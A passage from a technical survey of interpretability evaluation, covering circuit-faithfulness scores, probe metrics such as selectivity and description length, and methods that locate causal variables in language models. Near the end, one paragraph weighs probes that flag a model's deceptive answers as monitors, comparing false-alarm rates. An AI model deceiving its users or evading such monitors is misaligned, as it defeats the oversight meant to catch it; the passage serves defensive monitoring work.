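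The 85 circuits aren't 85 rival mechanisms, because they include the full network and some probably contain others. The criterion is also looser than KL divergence, because a circuit only has to give the right final answer and can be much less confident than the model. A stricter output measure would probably eliminate many of the circuits. But the researchers also undercounted, for instance by ignoring gates spread over several neurons and, in the larger experiments, by skipping denser circuits.

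If several circuits tie for the best score, two methods can return different circuits with perfect scores, and the scores can't be used to rank the methods by how close their circuits are to the model's own computation. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation either, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. The interchangeable circuits in Pythia suggest that such ties also occur in trained language models.

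### The BlackboxNLP 2025 competition

BlackboxNLP 2025, a workshop on interpreting language models, held an open competition on MIB's scores as its shared task. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods in three ways. Their parallel ensemble averages the edge scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble starts edge pruning from the EAP-IG-inputs scores, and a hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

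Nikankin and colleagues worked on selecting edges after scoring. They resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples. They filled a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that had the most positive scores and the rest with those whose scores were largest in magnitude. They also used integer programming instead of greedy selection. The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

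The table compares the best entry with the best baseline in each column that has an entry.

| Task and model | CMD: baseline | CMD: entry | CPR: baseline | CPR: entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 3.20 | 3.01 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.08 | 2.39 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
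| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| ARC Easy, Gemma-2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.70 | 1.63 |

On CMD, where lower is better, the entries win three columns by 0.01 each, tie two and lose four. The win on GPT-2 small is doubtful because the CMD table omits exact edge patching, which had scored 0.02 there in MIB. The 0.45 comes from Nikankin and colleagues' method. That task has only 110 training prompts, but the same method scores 0.08 and 0.07 on the other two models with the same number of prompts, so a shortage of data alone doesn't explain the poor score.

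The gains on CPR are larger, up to 0.31, but four of the five wins are in columns where the baseline was already above 1. In that range, a higher CPR no longer indicates that a circuit explains the model better.

The comparison may also mix two test sets. Arad and colleagues label all these scores as private test set results, but the baseline figures match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public set. For EAP on ARC Easy with Llama-3.1, for example, the shared-task table gives 0.11, which is the public score, while the private one is 0.20. If the entries' scores really are private, a difference of 0.01 could come from the change of test set.

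No independent test confirms the gains. The table's column for AUROC on the model with a known circuit is blank for every entry. Still, the methods are sensible. Averaging several estimates and discarding unstable edges both reduce selection on noise, so they should make edge scores more reliable. Averaging helps less when the estimates have similar errors, as those from three variants of EAP probably do. Neither technique helps to choose between circuits that reproduce the model equally well. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner and say that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

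### What a good score is still worth

One argument for optimizing faithfulness is that every correct circuit should score well, because a circuit that can't reproduce the behaviour under a suitable ablation is missing something. A low score is therefore strong evidence against a circuit, even if a high one is weaker evidence for it. Some researchers want only a small subgraph that predicts or controls the model, and for them the score is close to the goal. Méloux and colleagues take this pragmatic position seriously and suggest that researchers state which purpose an explanation should serve.

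Held-out prompts also work well against selection on noise. GPT-2 small has roughly $2^{2600}$ possible circuits with 1% of its edges, so a search has enormous room to overfit. Take a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers. For $N$ circuits and $n$ independent prompts, a standard bound says that, with 95% probability, no circuit's true error exceeds its measured error by more than

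$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

On MIB's 10,000 training prompts for IOI, this bound allows a gap of 0.30 between measured and true scores for a search over all those circuits. The allowed gap is 0.04 for one finished circuit on 1,000 new prompts, and 0.06 for a hundred submissions to the same private test set. With the 50 multiple-choice questions, one circuit's score can still be off by 0.17. A method that leads by a wide margin on a large private set has almost certainly found more faithful circuits.

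But the new prompts come from the same task and are scored with the same ablation. In the OR-gate model, the one-head circuit would score perfectly on any number of new prompts on which both heads are active.

The reply's last point is that optimizers do recover some known circuits. Edge pruning, from Bhaskar and colleagues, perfectly recovers the circuits in two Tracr models, and ACDC does the same on such models with zero ablation. So optimizing a behavioural score can lead to the true circuit. But these cases are easy, because the reference circuits for the two usual Tracr programs have only 10 and 15 edges, and a compiled program is unlikely to compute the same thing twice. Success on these models therefore doesn't show how a method handles backup components.

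The evidence supports using faithfulness to reject circuits and to separate methods whose scores are far apart, but not to conclude that a small lead among the top methods means better recovery of the mechanism.

### Controls

Four controls help to show whether a method's lead reflects recovery or only optimization.

| Control | Result that favours recovery | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score every circuit with an ablation that no method used in its search | The methods keep the same order | Ablations preserve different information, so even a correct circuit can lose points |
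| Repeat the search on a reset model | Scores are much worse than on the trained model | A search can improve a scrambled model by switching parts of it off |
| Disable the same components in the circuit and in the model (completeness) | Both change in the same way | Random choices can miss the most damaging set |
| Search a model with a planted circuit | The method returns the planted edges | Such models are small and artificial |

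Under the new ablation, the order of the methods is more informative than their absolute scores. A circuit that explains only which name GPT-2 chooses should score badly under zero ablation. A change in order is the warning sign because all the competing circuits have this same disadvantage.

A reset model is useful only if each method searches it with the same settings and budget as the trained model. Suppose method A reaches a KL divergence of 0.20 on the trained model and 0.60 on the reset one, while B reaches 0.25 and 2.00. A scores better on the trained model, but it also scores far better on the reset model, where there is nothing to find, so its lead of 0.05 may come from flexibility. Scoring an empty circuit on both models shows how much of the improvement comes from switching components off.

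Completeness addresses redundancy most directly. In the OR-gate model, disabling the one-head circuit's only head changes the circuit's output from 1 to 0, while the full model still outputs 1 through the other head. Faithfulness alone gives both circuits a perfect score.

Planted circuits should also include redundancy. The OR-gate model is tiny, takes little compute to run, and exposes a failure that standard Tracr programs can miss. Recovering both heads in this model as well as the Tracr circuits is a harder test than recovering the Tracr circuits alone.

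## Comparing probes: accuracy, selectivity and description length

A circuit can score well without matching the model's mechanism, and probes have a similar problem. Researchers often use probe accuracy to rank models, layers or kinds of probe. But a probe is a trained classifier, so part of its accuracy may come from what the probe learned rather than from anything the model computed.

Researchers developed most of the remedies between 2018 and 2020. The scores are still used, but the models they were developed on are now outdated. These were mainly ELMo, which has a layer of context-free word vectors followed by two recurrent layers, and BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in missing words.

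### Untrained networks also score well

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared recurrent networks trained on tasks such as translation with an untrained one whose weights were random. Probes predicted each word's part of speech (45 tags) or its supertag, a finer label for its grammatical role (1,327 tags). Probes on the untrained network were only 3 percentage points less accurate than those on the best trained network for parts of speech, and 8 points less accurate for supertags.

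Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorizing which combinations of words go with which tags. When they trained the probes on only 1% of the labelled sentences, the untrained network scored below every trained one, and below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. Probes also identified neighbouring words better from the untrained network than from any trained one. An untrained network apparently preserves enough of its input for a strong probe with plenty of data to learn the task on its own.

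### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures a probe's capacity to memorize with a control task, which assigns a random tag to each word type (each distinct word) and uses that tag for every occurrence. If "cat" is assigned "verb", it has that tag in every sentence. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing each word's tag. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the control task.

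These are the results for ELMo's first recurrent layer. In the dependency task, the probe must find the word that each word grammatically depends on. The bilinear probe is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words.

| Task | Probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
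| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On parts of speech, the MLPs are 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, but they learn the meaningless labels almost as well as the real ones. On dependencies, the bilinear probe is the least accurate and the most selective. Hewitt and Liang don't conclude that it is the best choice, because they think a bilinear function may be unable to extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, which would justify using an MLP.

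Selectivity also depends on the probe's settings. Shrinking the one-layer MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised its selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the usual way to regularize a probe, hardly raised the MLPs' selectivity but raised the bilinear probe's to 16.7. A comparison at default settings can therefore reflect the choice of defaults more than differences between kinds of probe.

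A control task must give every occurrence of a word type the same random label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey that still presents selectivity as the check on probe accuracy, describes control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs but omits this condition. If each occurrence had its own random label, no probe could predict held-out labels better than chance. Control accuracy would then be about the same for every probe, and selectivity would rank probes just as accuracy does.

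### Two ELMo layers that change places

Hewitt and Liang then used selectivity to compare ELMo's two recurrent layers. (The dependency scores for layer 1 differ slightly from those above.)

| Task and probe | Accuracy, layer 1 | Accuracy, layer 2 | Selectivity, layer 1 | Selectivity, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 96.6 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Part of speech, MLP | 97.3 | 97.0 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
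| Dependency, bilinear | 89.7 | 84.5 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Dependency, MLP | 92.5 | 89.5 | −1.0 | 1.4 |

Layer 1 is more accurate in every row, while layer 2 is more selective in three of the four. According to the paper's text, layer 2 is more selective for all probes, but in the bilinear row layer 1 is slightly more selective.

The reversal is explained by the linear probe's control accuracy, which falls 6.0 points, from 71.2% on layer 1 to 65.2% on layer 2. Part-of-speech accuracy falls only 0.6 points, so selectivity rises by 5.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on layer 1 rely more on word identity, which is a strong clue to part of speech. That is plausible, but selectivity can't establish it, because even a layer that represented parts of speech perfectly would have lower selectivity if it also made word identity easy to read.

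An experiment in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points to the same weakness. The paper's probe, which prompts the language model, reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the worst probe by selectivity, which contradicted another test in the same paper. The representation supplies the identity of each word, so the probe only has to attach a label to it, whereas control tasks assume that the representation contributes nothing to learning the random labels.

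Selectivity is more convincing when it is used to compare trained representations with untrained baselines. With an MLP probe, an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors scores 97.1% on part-of-speech tagging, and ELMo's second layer scores 97.0%. The untrained network's selectivity is 1.6, compared with 8.8 for ELMo's second layer.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. Suppose Alice has the activations $x$ and the labels $y$, and wants to send the labels to Bob, who has only the activations. If Alice's probe gives the correct label a probability $p$, an ideal code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for it, so better predictions make the message shorter. Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message must also include the bits needed to convey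 it. The total number of bits is the description length, or codelength, and shorter is better.

The online code covers that cost indirectly. Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without using a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses hers to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all $n$ labels have arrived:

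$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Here $t_S = n$, and the probe with parameters $\theta_i$ has seen only the first $t_i$ labels.

For example, take 800 labels with four possible values, and two representations, A and B. Suppose that a probe trained on all 800 labels is 95% accurate on new data with either one. The probes learn faster from A:

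| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Bits per label, A | Bits per label, B | Total, A | Total, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | – | 2.0 | 2.0 | 200 | 200 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 50 | 160 |
| Next 200 | 200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 60 | 200 |
| Last 400 | 400 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 80 | 160 |
| All 800 | | | | 390 | 720 |

Accuracy can't separate A from B, but B's codelength is nearly twice A's. Without any probe, the message would take 1,600 bits.

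Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which explicitly includes the information in the probe's weights in the description length and needs a special kind of probe. Their online code works with ordinary probes and trains ten of them, each on between 0.1% and 50% of the data.

These are their results for ELMo with a two-layer MLP, where layer 0 is the context-free word vectors:

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Online codelength, real tags (kbits) | Online codelength, control (kbits) |
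|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, probes predict the random control labels more accurately than the real labels, but the control labels take 75% more bits. The same reversal in accuracy appears in eight of the ten probe settings that Voita and Titov tried. They call accuracy wrong in these cases, which seems too harsh, because the control labels are more predictable from layer 0. Layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every sentence, which is enough to determine its control label but not to decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb. The control labels take more bits because a probe has to learn them one word at a time.

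The accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2 changes with the random seed. One seed gives 97.48% for layer 1 and 97.31% for layer 2, while another gives 97.38% and 97.48%. The codelengths are well separated across five seeds, and layer 1 has the shorter one.

Layer 1 ranks above layer 2 by codelength but below it by selectivity. This reversal comes from subtracting a control, and it happens whether we measure accuracy or bits. If we subtract each layer's real codelength from its control codelength, the difference is 419 kbits for layer 1 and 602 kbits for layer 2, which puts layer 2 ahead again.

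Codelength also separates trained networks from random ones more clearly than accuracy does. In a second set of experiments, part-of-speech probes reached 97.8% accuracy on the first layer of a trained ELMo and 95.7% on a version with random recurrent layers. The online code was 53% longer for the random version (294 kbits against 192).

The two codes mostly agree on which representation is better. In deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, however, trained layer 2 does slightly worse than the random network under the variational code (56.8 kbits against 54.3) but clearly better under the online code (55 against 65). On named entities, layer 1 does better than layer 2 under the variational code (27 against 30) but worse under the online code (27 against 26). A paper that ranks representations by codelength should therefore name the code it used.

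### The argument for the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the premise that a probe should be simple. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a tag $T$ and a representation $R$, which is how much knowing $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. For any probe $q$,

$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

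where $H(T)$ is the entropy of the tags and $H_q$ is the probe's cross-entropy loss. The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence from the true tag distribution to the probe's predictions. A better probe makes the gap smaller, and a limit on complexity can only make the estimate worse. On this view there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it. They also ask why a score should punish memorization, since memorizing words is a large part of knowing a language.

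BERT almost certainly gives a different vector to every word in every sentence, so in principle one could reconstruct the sentence from its vectors. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the plain text, and the same is true of any other model with this property. Perfect probes would therefore rank all these models equal. Pimentel and colleagues accept this awkward consequence of the argument. They say the useful question is how easily a probe can extract the information, and they leave the definition of "easily" to others.

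Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT can't contain less information than fastText about a word's part of speech, yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages, by as much as 4.2% of the tag entropy in Turkish. For dependency labels, the estimate for BERT was higher in all eleven languages, by at most 12%. Each estimate is only a lower bound, so a higher one doesn't prove that a representation contains more information.

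### Accuracy against complexity

Later in 2020, an overlapping group (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) argued in *Pareto Probing* that neither accuracy nor probe simplicity is enough on its own. Ranking by accuracy alone has the problem just described. Ranking by simplicity alone puts a one-hot encoding first, which only identifies the word, because a very simple probe can use little else.

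They therefore plot accuracy against complexity and keep the probes that no other probe beats on both. Their measures of complexity include the size of a linear probe's weight matrix and how well a probe can memorize shuffled labels. The resulting Pareto curves can cross. On English parts of speech, one-hot encodings lead among simple probes and ALBERT, a relative of BERT, leads among complex ones. A researcher who fixes the probe's size has picked one point on these curves. (Sparse probing, a score for SAEs, does this by limiting the probe to a few latents.)

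In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot encodings and fastText beat BERT at predicting parts of speech at every level of probe complexity. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task, since looking up a word's tag in the training data is already 86% accurate in English. On full dependency parsing, where context matters much more, the area under the curve in English is 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. Marathi is an exception, with 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText, though its treebank has only about 3,000 training words.

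### Do the criteria choose the same probe?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, try to reconcile the two sides by splitting a probe's loss into parts:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

A low loss can come from an informative representation (high $I$) or from a probe that fits well (low $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$). When we compare two probes on the same representation, $I$ is fixed, so the probe with the lower loss gives the better estimate of $I$, as Pimentel and colleagues say. Both terms can change if we compare two representations instead, so Hewitt and Liang are right to worry that a better score may reflect the probe rather than the representation.

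Zhu and Rudzicz also compare selectivity with information gain, the advantage of a representation over a randomized version of itself. If both are measured by loss and the randomization is ideal, the errors of the two criteria differ only by constants. They tested this by training probes with more than 10,000 settings on multilingual BERT, and report that the criteria "highly agree". The rank correlations are 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 would be full agreement. They consider these high because accuracy and loss versions of the same criterion correlate no better (0.06 to 0.18). A more natural reading is that all these criteria agree poorly, so the choice between them will often change which probe looks best.

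### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

None of the scores so far tests whether the model uses what the probe reads. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test this in *Amnesic Probing* by removing a property from BERT's last layer and checking how well BERT still predicts words. They train a linear probe for the property, project the activations so that this probe can no longer read the property from them, and repeat with new probes until none does better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

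BERT's word accuracy was about 94% before any removal. The last column below is the accuracy after random removal minus the accuracy after removing the property.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Extra damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 5.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 44.2 |
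| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 27.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 9.4 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | −0.5 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | −0.5 |

Probes detect phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which gets about 59%, but removing the boundary information doesn't hurt BERT's performance. This layer therefore contains information that BERT apparently doesn't need, which probe accuracy alone would not have shown.

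Elazar and colleagues go further and report that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance (p = 0.871). This result is weaker than it looks because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves almost nothing, and random removal is nearly as destructive. If we rank properties by damage beyond that of random removal instead of total damage, dependency labels drop from first to fourth, and the rank correlation with probe accuracy goes from about −0.09 to 0.58. The extra damage for dependency labels may be underestimated, because word accuracy had little further to fall. Neither correlation means much with only six properties, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence.

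More precise removal would help. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) broadly reproduces the original findings and tests two alternatives. Mean projection removes the directions that separate the classes' average activations, and LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents every linear probe from detecting the classes. Both remove about as many directions as there are labels, or about 40 for dependency labels instead of 738.

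### Controls for newer models

Researchers still use control tasks on larger models, adapting them to the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B to predict which hidden states from a chain of thought will succeed when patched into another run. States from earlier positions in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position.

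One of the paper's controls therefore gives every state at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any link between a label and its individual state. A control based on word types would not have revealed the position shortcut. Selectivity against the shuffled labels, measured as a difference in AUROC, is positive for all 50 probes in the main analysis, with means of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. These probes therefore use information beyond position.

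### Which score answers which question

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Can any probe recover the property? | Accuracy or loss of the best probe |
| Does the probe depend on a particular shortcut? | Selectivity, with a control built around that shortcut |
| Which layer makes the property easiest to learn? | Codelength, with the same probe and code for every layer |
| Does the order depend on the size of the probe? | Pareto curve |
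| Does the model use the property? | Damage from removal, beyond that of an equal random removal |
| Will the probe work as a monitor? | Detections and false alarms on data from the intended setting |

A probe that flags deceptive answers can be useful even if the model never uses the direction that the probe reads. Its test data should include kinds of conversation that were absent from training. Accuracy on a balanced test set can also rank the less useful probe first. Suppose probe A flags 95% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones, while probe B flags 70% and 0.1%. On a test set with equal numbers of each, A is 95% accurate and B about 85%. If only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive in practice, among 100,000 answers A catches 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raises 4,995 false alarms, while B catches 70 and raises about 100. A team that has to read every flagged answer would probably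 prefer B.

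## Comparing methods that locate causal variables: cause and isolation

A probe can show that a hidden vector encodes a city's country, and removing that information can show whether the model depends on it. Neither test shows which part of the vector encodes only the country. Methods that locate causal variables look for that part, and researchers test these methods by swapping the located part between two prompts.

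### What each method swaps

Take the base prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt "Tokyo is a large city". Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the model's hidden vectors for the two city names in the same layer. An interchange intervention runs the base prompt but replaces $h_b$ with

$$h_b + P\,(h_s - h_b)$$

where the matrix $P$ selects what to swap. If it selects the continent, the model should answer "Asia". The methods differ in how they choose $P$:

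- The full-vector swap takes everything ($P = I$) and serves as a baseline.
- DBM (differential binary masking) learns which neurons to swap, where a neuron is one dimension of the vector. $P$ is diagonal, with ones for the selected neurons and zeros elsewhere.
- PCA (principal component analysis) finds the directions along which activations vary most, and a separate step selects some of them.
- DAS (distributed alignment search), from Geiger and colleagues, learns $k$ perpendicular directions by gradient descent so that swapping them produces the expected answers. If these unit vectors are the rows of $W$, then $P = W^\top W$.

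SAE-based methods encode both vectors, swap selected latents and decode the result. This doesn't fit the formula exactly, because the encoding is non-linear.

Only DAS uses the expected answers to learn its directions. PCA and SAEs learn theirs from unlabelled activations and use labels only to choose among them. When DAS scores higher, its advantage is therefore partly due to supervision.

### Cause, isolation and their mean

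*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares these methods on Llama2-7B, using attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each attribute gets a cause score and an isolation score. Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the swap changes the answer to the source's value. Isolation is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. For example, after a continent swap, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The overall score is the mean of cause and isolation.

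| | Cause | Isolation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-vector swap, ideal case | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| No swap, ideal case | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Method A (invented) | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Method B (invented) | 62 | 85 | 73.5 |

Method B has the higher mean of the cause and isolation scores, although method A scores higher on cause. Weighting the two scores equally is a choice, and A would rank first if cause counted for more than 58% of the total.

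These are the published results for cities held out of training. The last column gives the mean over all five kinds of entity. RLAP (relaxed linear adversarial probe) searches for the directions whose removal most degrades a linear classifier's performance. MDBM and MDAS are multi-task versions of DBM and DAS that add isolation to the training loss.

| Method | Cause, cities | Isolation, cities | Mean, cities | Mean, all entities |
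|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 60.1 |
| DAS | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 56.5 |
| MDBM | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 | 53.7 |
| DBM | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 | 52.2 |
| SAE | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 | 48.6 |
| RLAP | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| PCA | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.5 |

DAS ranks first of seven methods on cause but sixth on isolation, while the SAE ranks last on cause and second on isolation. Both keep these ranks when the test uses new prompt templates instead of new cities. The training losses explain much of this, since DAS optimizes only cause while MDAS optimizes both scores. Goodhart's law is therefore a concern here too. MDAS has a higher mean score than DAS, but DAS would score higher on cities if cause received more than about 71% of the weight. Someone who wants to edit one fact without side effects has good reason to prefer MDAS.

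The full-vector swap averages 40.5 over all entities, well below the ideal 50. It makes the same swap whichever attribute is the target, so if its cause and isolation scores total less than 100, some answers match neither entity. Model errors on ordinary prompts explain only part of the shortfall. Llama2-7B answers about 95% of these prompts correctly, so making no swap would score about 48, or slightly more if some pairs of entities share a value. The SAE and RLAP score barely higher than this no-swap baseline, and PCA scores clearly lower.

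A method that has found almost nothing can therefore have a mean near 50. For the size of physical objects, for example, DBM scores 2.0 on cause and 98.0 on isolation. The harmonic mean penalizes such imbalance. Using it to combine the two averages for cities moves the SAE from fifth place to last (36.8, against 38.4 for PCA) and puts MDBM ahead of DAS (61.8 against 60.3).

Averages over attributes also hide large differences, and the SAE's low average cause score does not reflect its performance on every attribute. For a city's country, the SAE has a cause score of 70.0 and an isolation score of 40.4, close to DBM's 70.6 and 44.8. For a city's language, the SAE's cause score is 5.0 and its isolation score is 91.8.

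Scores also depend on the kind of entity. On unseen verbs, PCA has the highest cause score of the seven methods (78.6) and the lowest isolation score (4.0). MDAS has the highest isolation score (90.2) and the lowest cause score (8.8), so the mean of its two scores is 49.5, below the 51.8 for DAS. The verb attributes include the past tense and the third-person singular, which both contain most of the verb, so it may be impossible to change one without changing the other. Huang and colleagues note that a model may not store two attributes separately.

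Each pair of scores also depends on how much the method swaps. Huang and colleagues found that larger features generally raise cause and lower isolation. They tuned each method to maximize the mean of the two scores, so the table shows only one point on each method's trade-off between them. They also ran the test only once, so the table doesn't include an estimate of the variation between runs.

The SAE result needs particular caution. Huang and colleagues trained their own SAE, chose its latents with a linear classifier, and left its reconstruction error in the swapped vector, which can by itself change the model's answers. *SAEBench* (2025) uses the same two scores but learns a mask over the latents, so its numbers aren't directly comparable. Small differences between SAEs may also be noise.

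### The best layer against the average layer

MIB's causal-variable track gives each method one score, the share of swaps that produce the answer a hypothesized causal model predicts. Mueller and colleagues report the average score across layers and the score in the best layer. Their causal model for multiple-choice questions has an order variable, which stores the position of the correct option, and an answer variable, which stores that option's letter.

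Suppose the base prompt labels its options A, B, C and D, and the second is correct. The source prompt labels them K, R, T and W, and the third is correct. Swapping the answer variable should produce T, the source's answer. Swapping the order variable should produce C, because it changes the correct position from second to third but keeps the base prompt's letters.

The first four columns below are for ARC Easy in Gemma-2. The last is for the color questions in Qwen-2.5.

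| Method | Answer, average | Answer, best layer | Order, average | Order, best layer | Order, best layer (Qwen-2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 94 | 76 | 88 | 100 |
| DBM | 82 | 99 | 63 | 80 | 99 |
| PCA with mask | 78 | 98 | 64 | 81 | 100 |
| SAE with mask | 70 | 89 | 54 | 70 | – |
| Full vector | 63 | 100 | 43 | 74 | 99 |

On the answer variable, DAS has the best average score and the full vector has the worst. But in the best layer, the full vector ranks first and DAS ranks fourth.

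The full vector scores 100 because the model predicts its next token from the last layer's vector at the last position, so replacing that entire vector guarantees the source's answer, as Mueller and colleagues point out. The test doesn't require anything to stay the same, so it measures cause without isolation, and the score doesn't show that the full vector can find a variable. A mask can also select every neuron, which would explain why DBM comes so close to 100. DAS could swap only half as many directions as the vector has dimensions.

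In most other layers, the vector mixes the answer with its position and other information, so a full swap also replaces information that should stay the same. DAS can still pick out the answer at nearly every layer, so the two methods reverse order when ranked by average score.

Copying the final answer can't transfer the order variable. Mueller and colleagues average scores over source prompts that change only the position, only the letters, or both. Swapping the full vector at the last token and layer gives the right result only for the first kind, so it should score about 33 if all three kinds count equally. The full vector's best score of 74 must come from another location, presumably one where the vector mostly carries the order. DAS still scores 14 points higher.

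In Qwen-2.5, though, the full vector scores 99 on the order variable for the color questions. At least one layer apparently carries the order and little else that affects the answer, so a method has almost nothing to separate. Whether a task tests separation therefore depends on the model and layer as well as the variable.

The best layer's score is useful to someone who needs one place to intervene, provided the test requires isolation. But picking the best of many layers tends to select lucky results, especially on a test set as small as the one for the color questions. The average is higher for methods that work in many layers, but some layers may not contain the variable. A sound method should fail in those layers, so a high average isn't necessarily a good sign.

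The choice between the average and the best layer also affects comparisons that don't involve the full vector. For the answer variable on color questions in Gemma-2, the SAE beats PCA on average (73 to 57) but loses in the best layer (90 to 96). Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 training examples were too few for good principal components.

MIB also includes part of RAVEL, with country, continent and language as the variables. Half the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another, so the single score is in effect the mean of cause and isolation. The full vector averages between 45 and 53 across variables and models, about what the idealized table predicts. DAS is clearly ahead, averaging 75 for continent in Gemma-2, against 66 for DBM and 64 for the SAE. In MIB, the SAE swap adds back the base vector's reconstruction error, and a learned mask selects the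 latents. With this setup, the SAE is much closer to DBM than it was on cause in the original RAVEL results.

For IOI, the score is the squared error in predicting the logit difference, so lower is better. DAS is best on both variables, scoring 2.20 for the position of the repeated name and 2.08 for its identity, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for the full vector. Even the best error on identity is large, because its square root, 1.44, is close to the 1.54 by which changing the identity signal moves the causal model's prediction. Some of this error may come from differences between prompts that the simple causal model ignores.

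### A carry variable that disappears

The choice of source prompt can make a method appear to find a variable when it has not. Mueller and colleagues look for the carried 1 in two-digit addition, using two kinds of source prompt. One kind changes the carry but keeps the rest of the calculation as similar as possible, such as the source 11 + 71 for the base prompt 17 + 75. Removing the carry should change the answer from 92 to 82. But 82 is also the answer to the source prompt, so a method that copies the output's tens digit passes without finding the carry.

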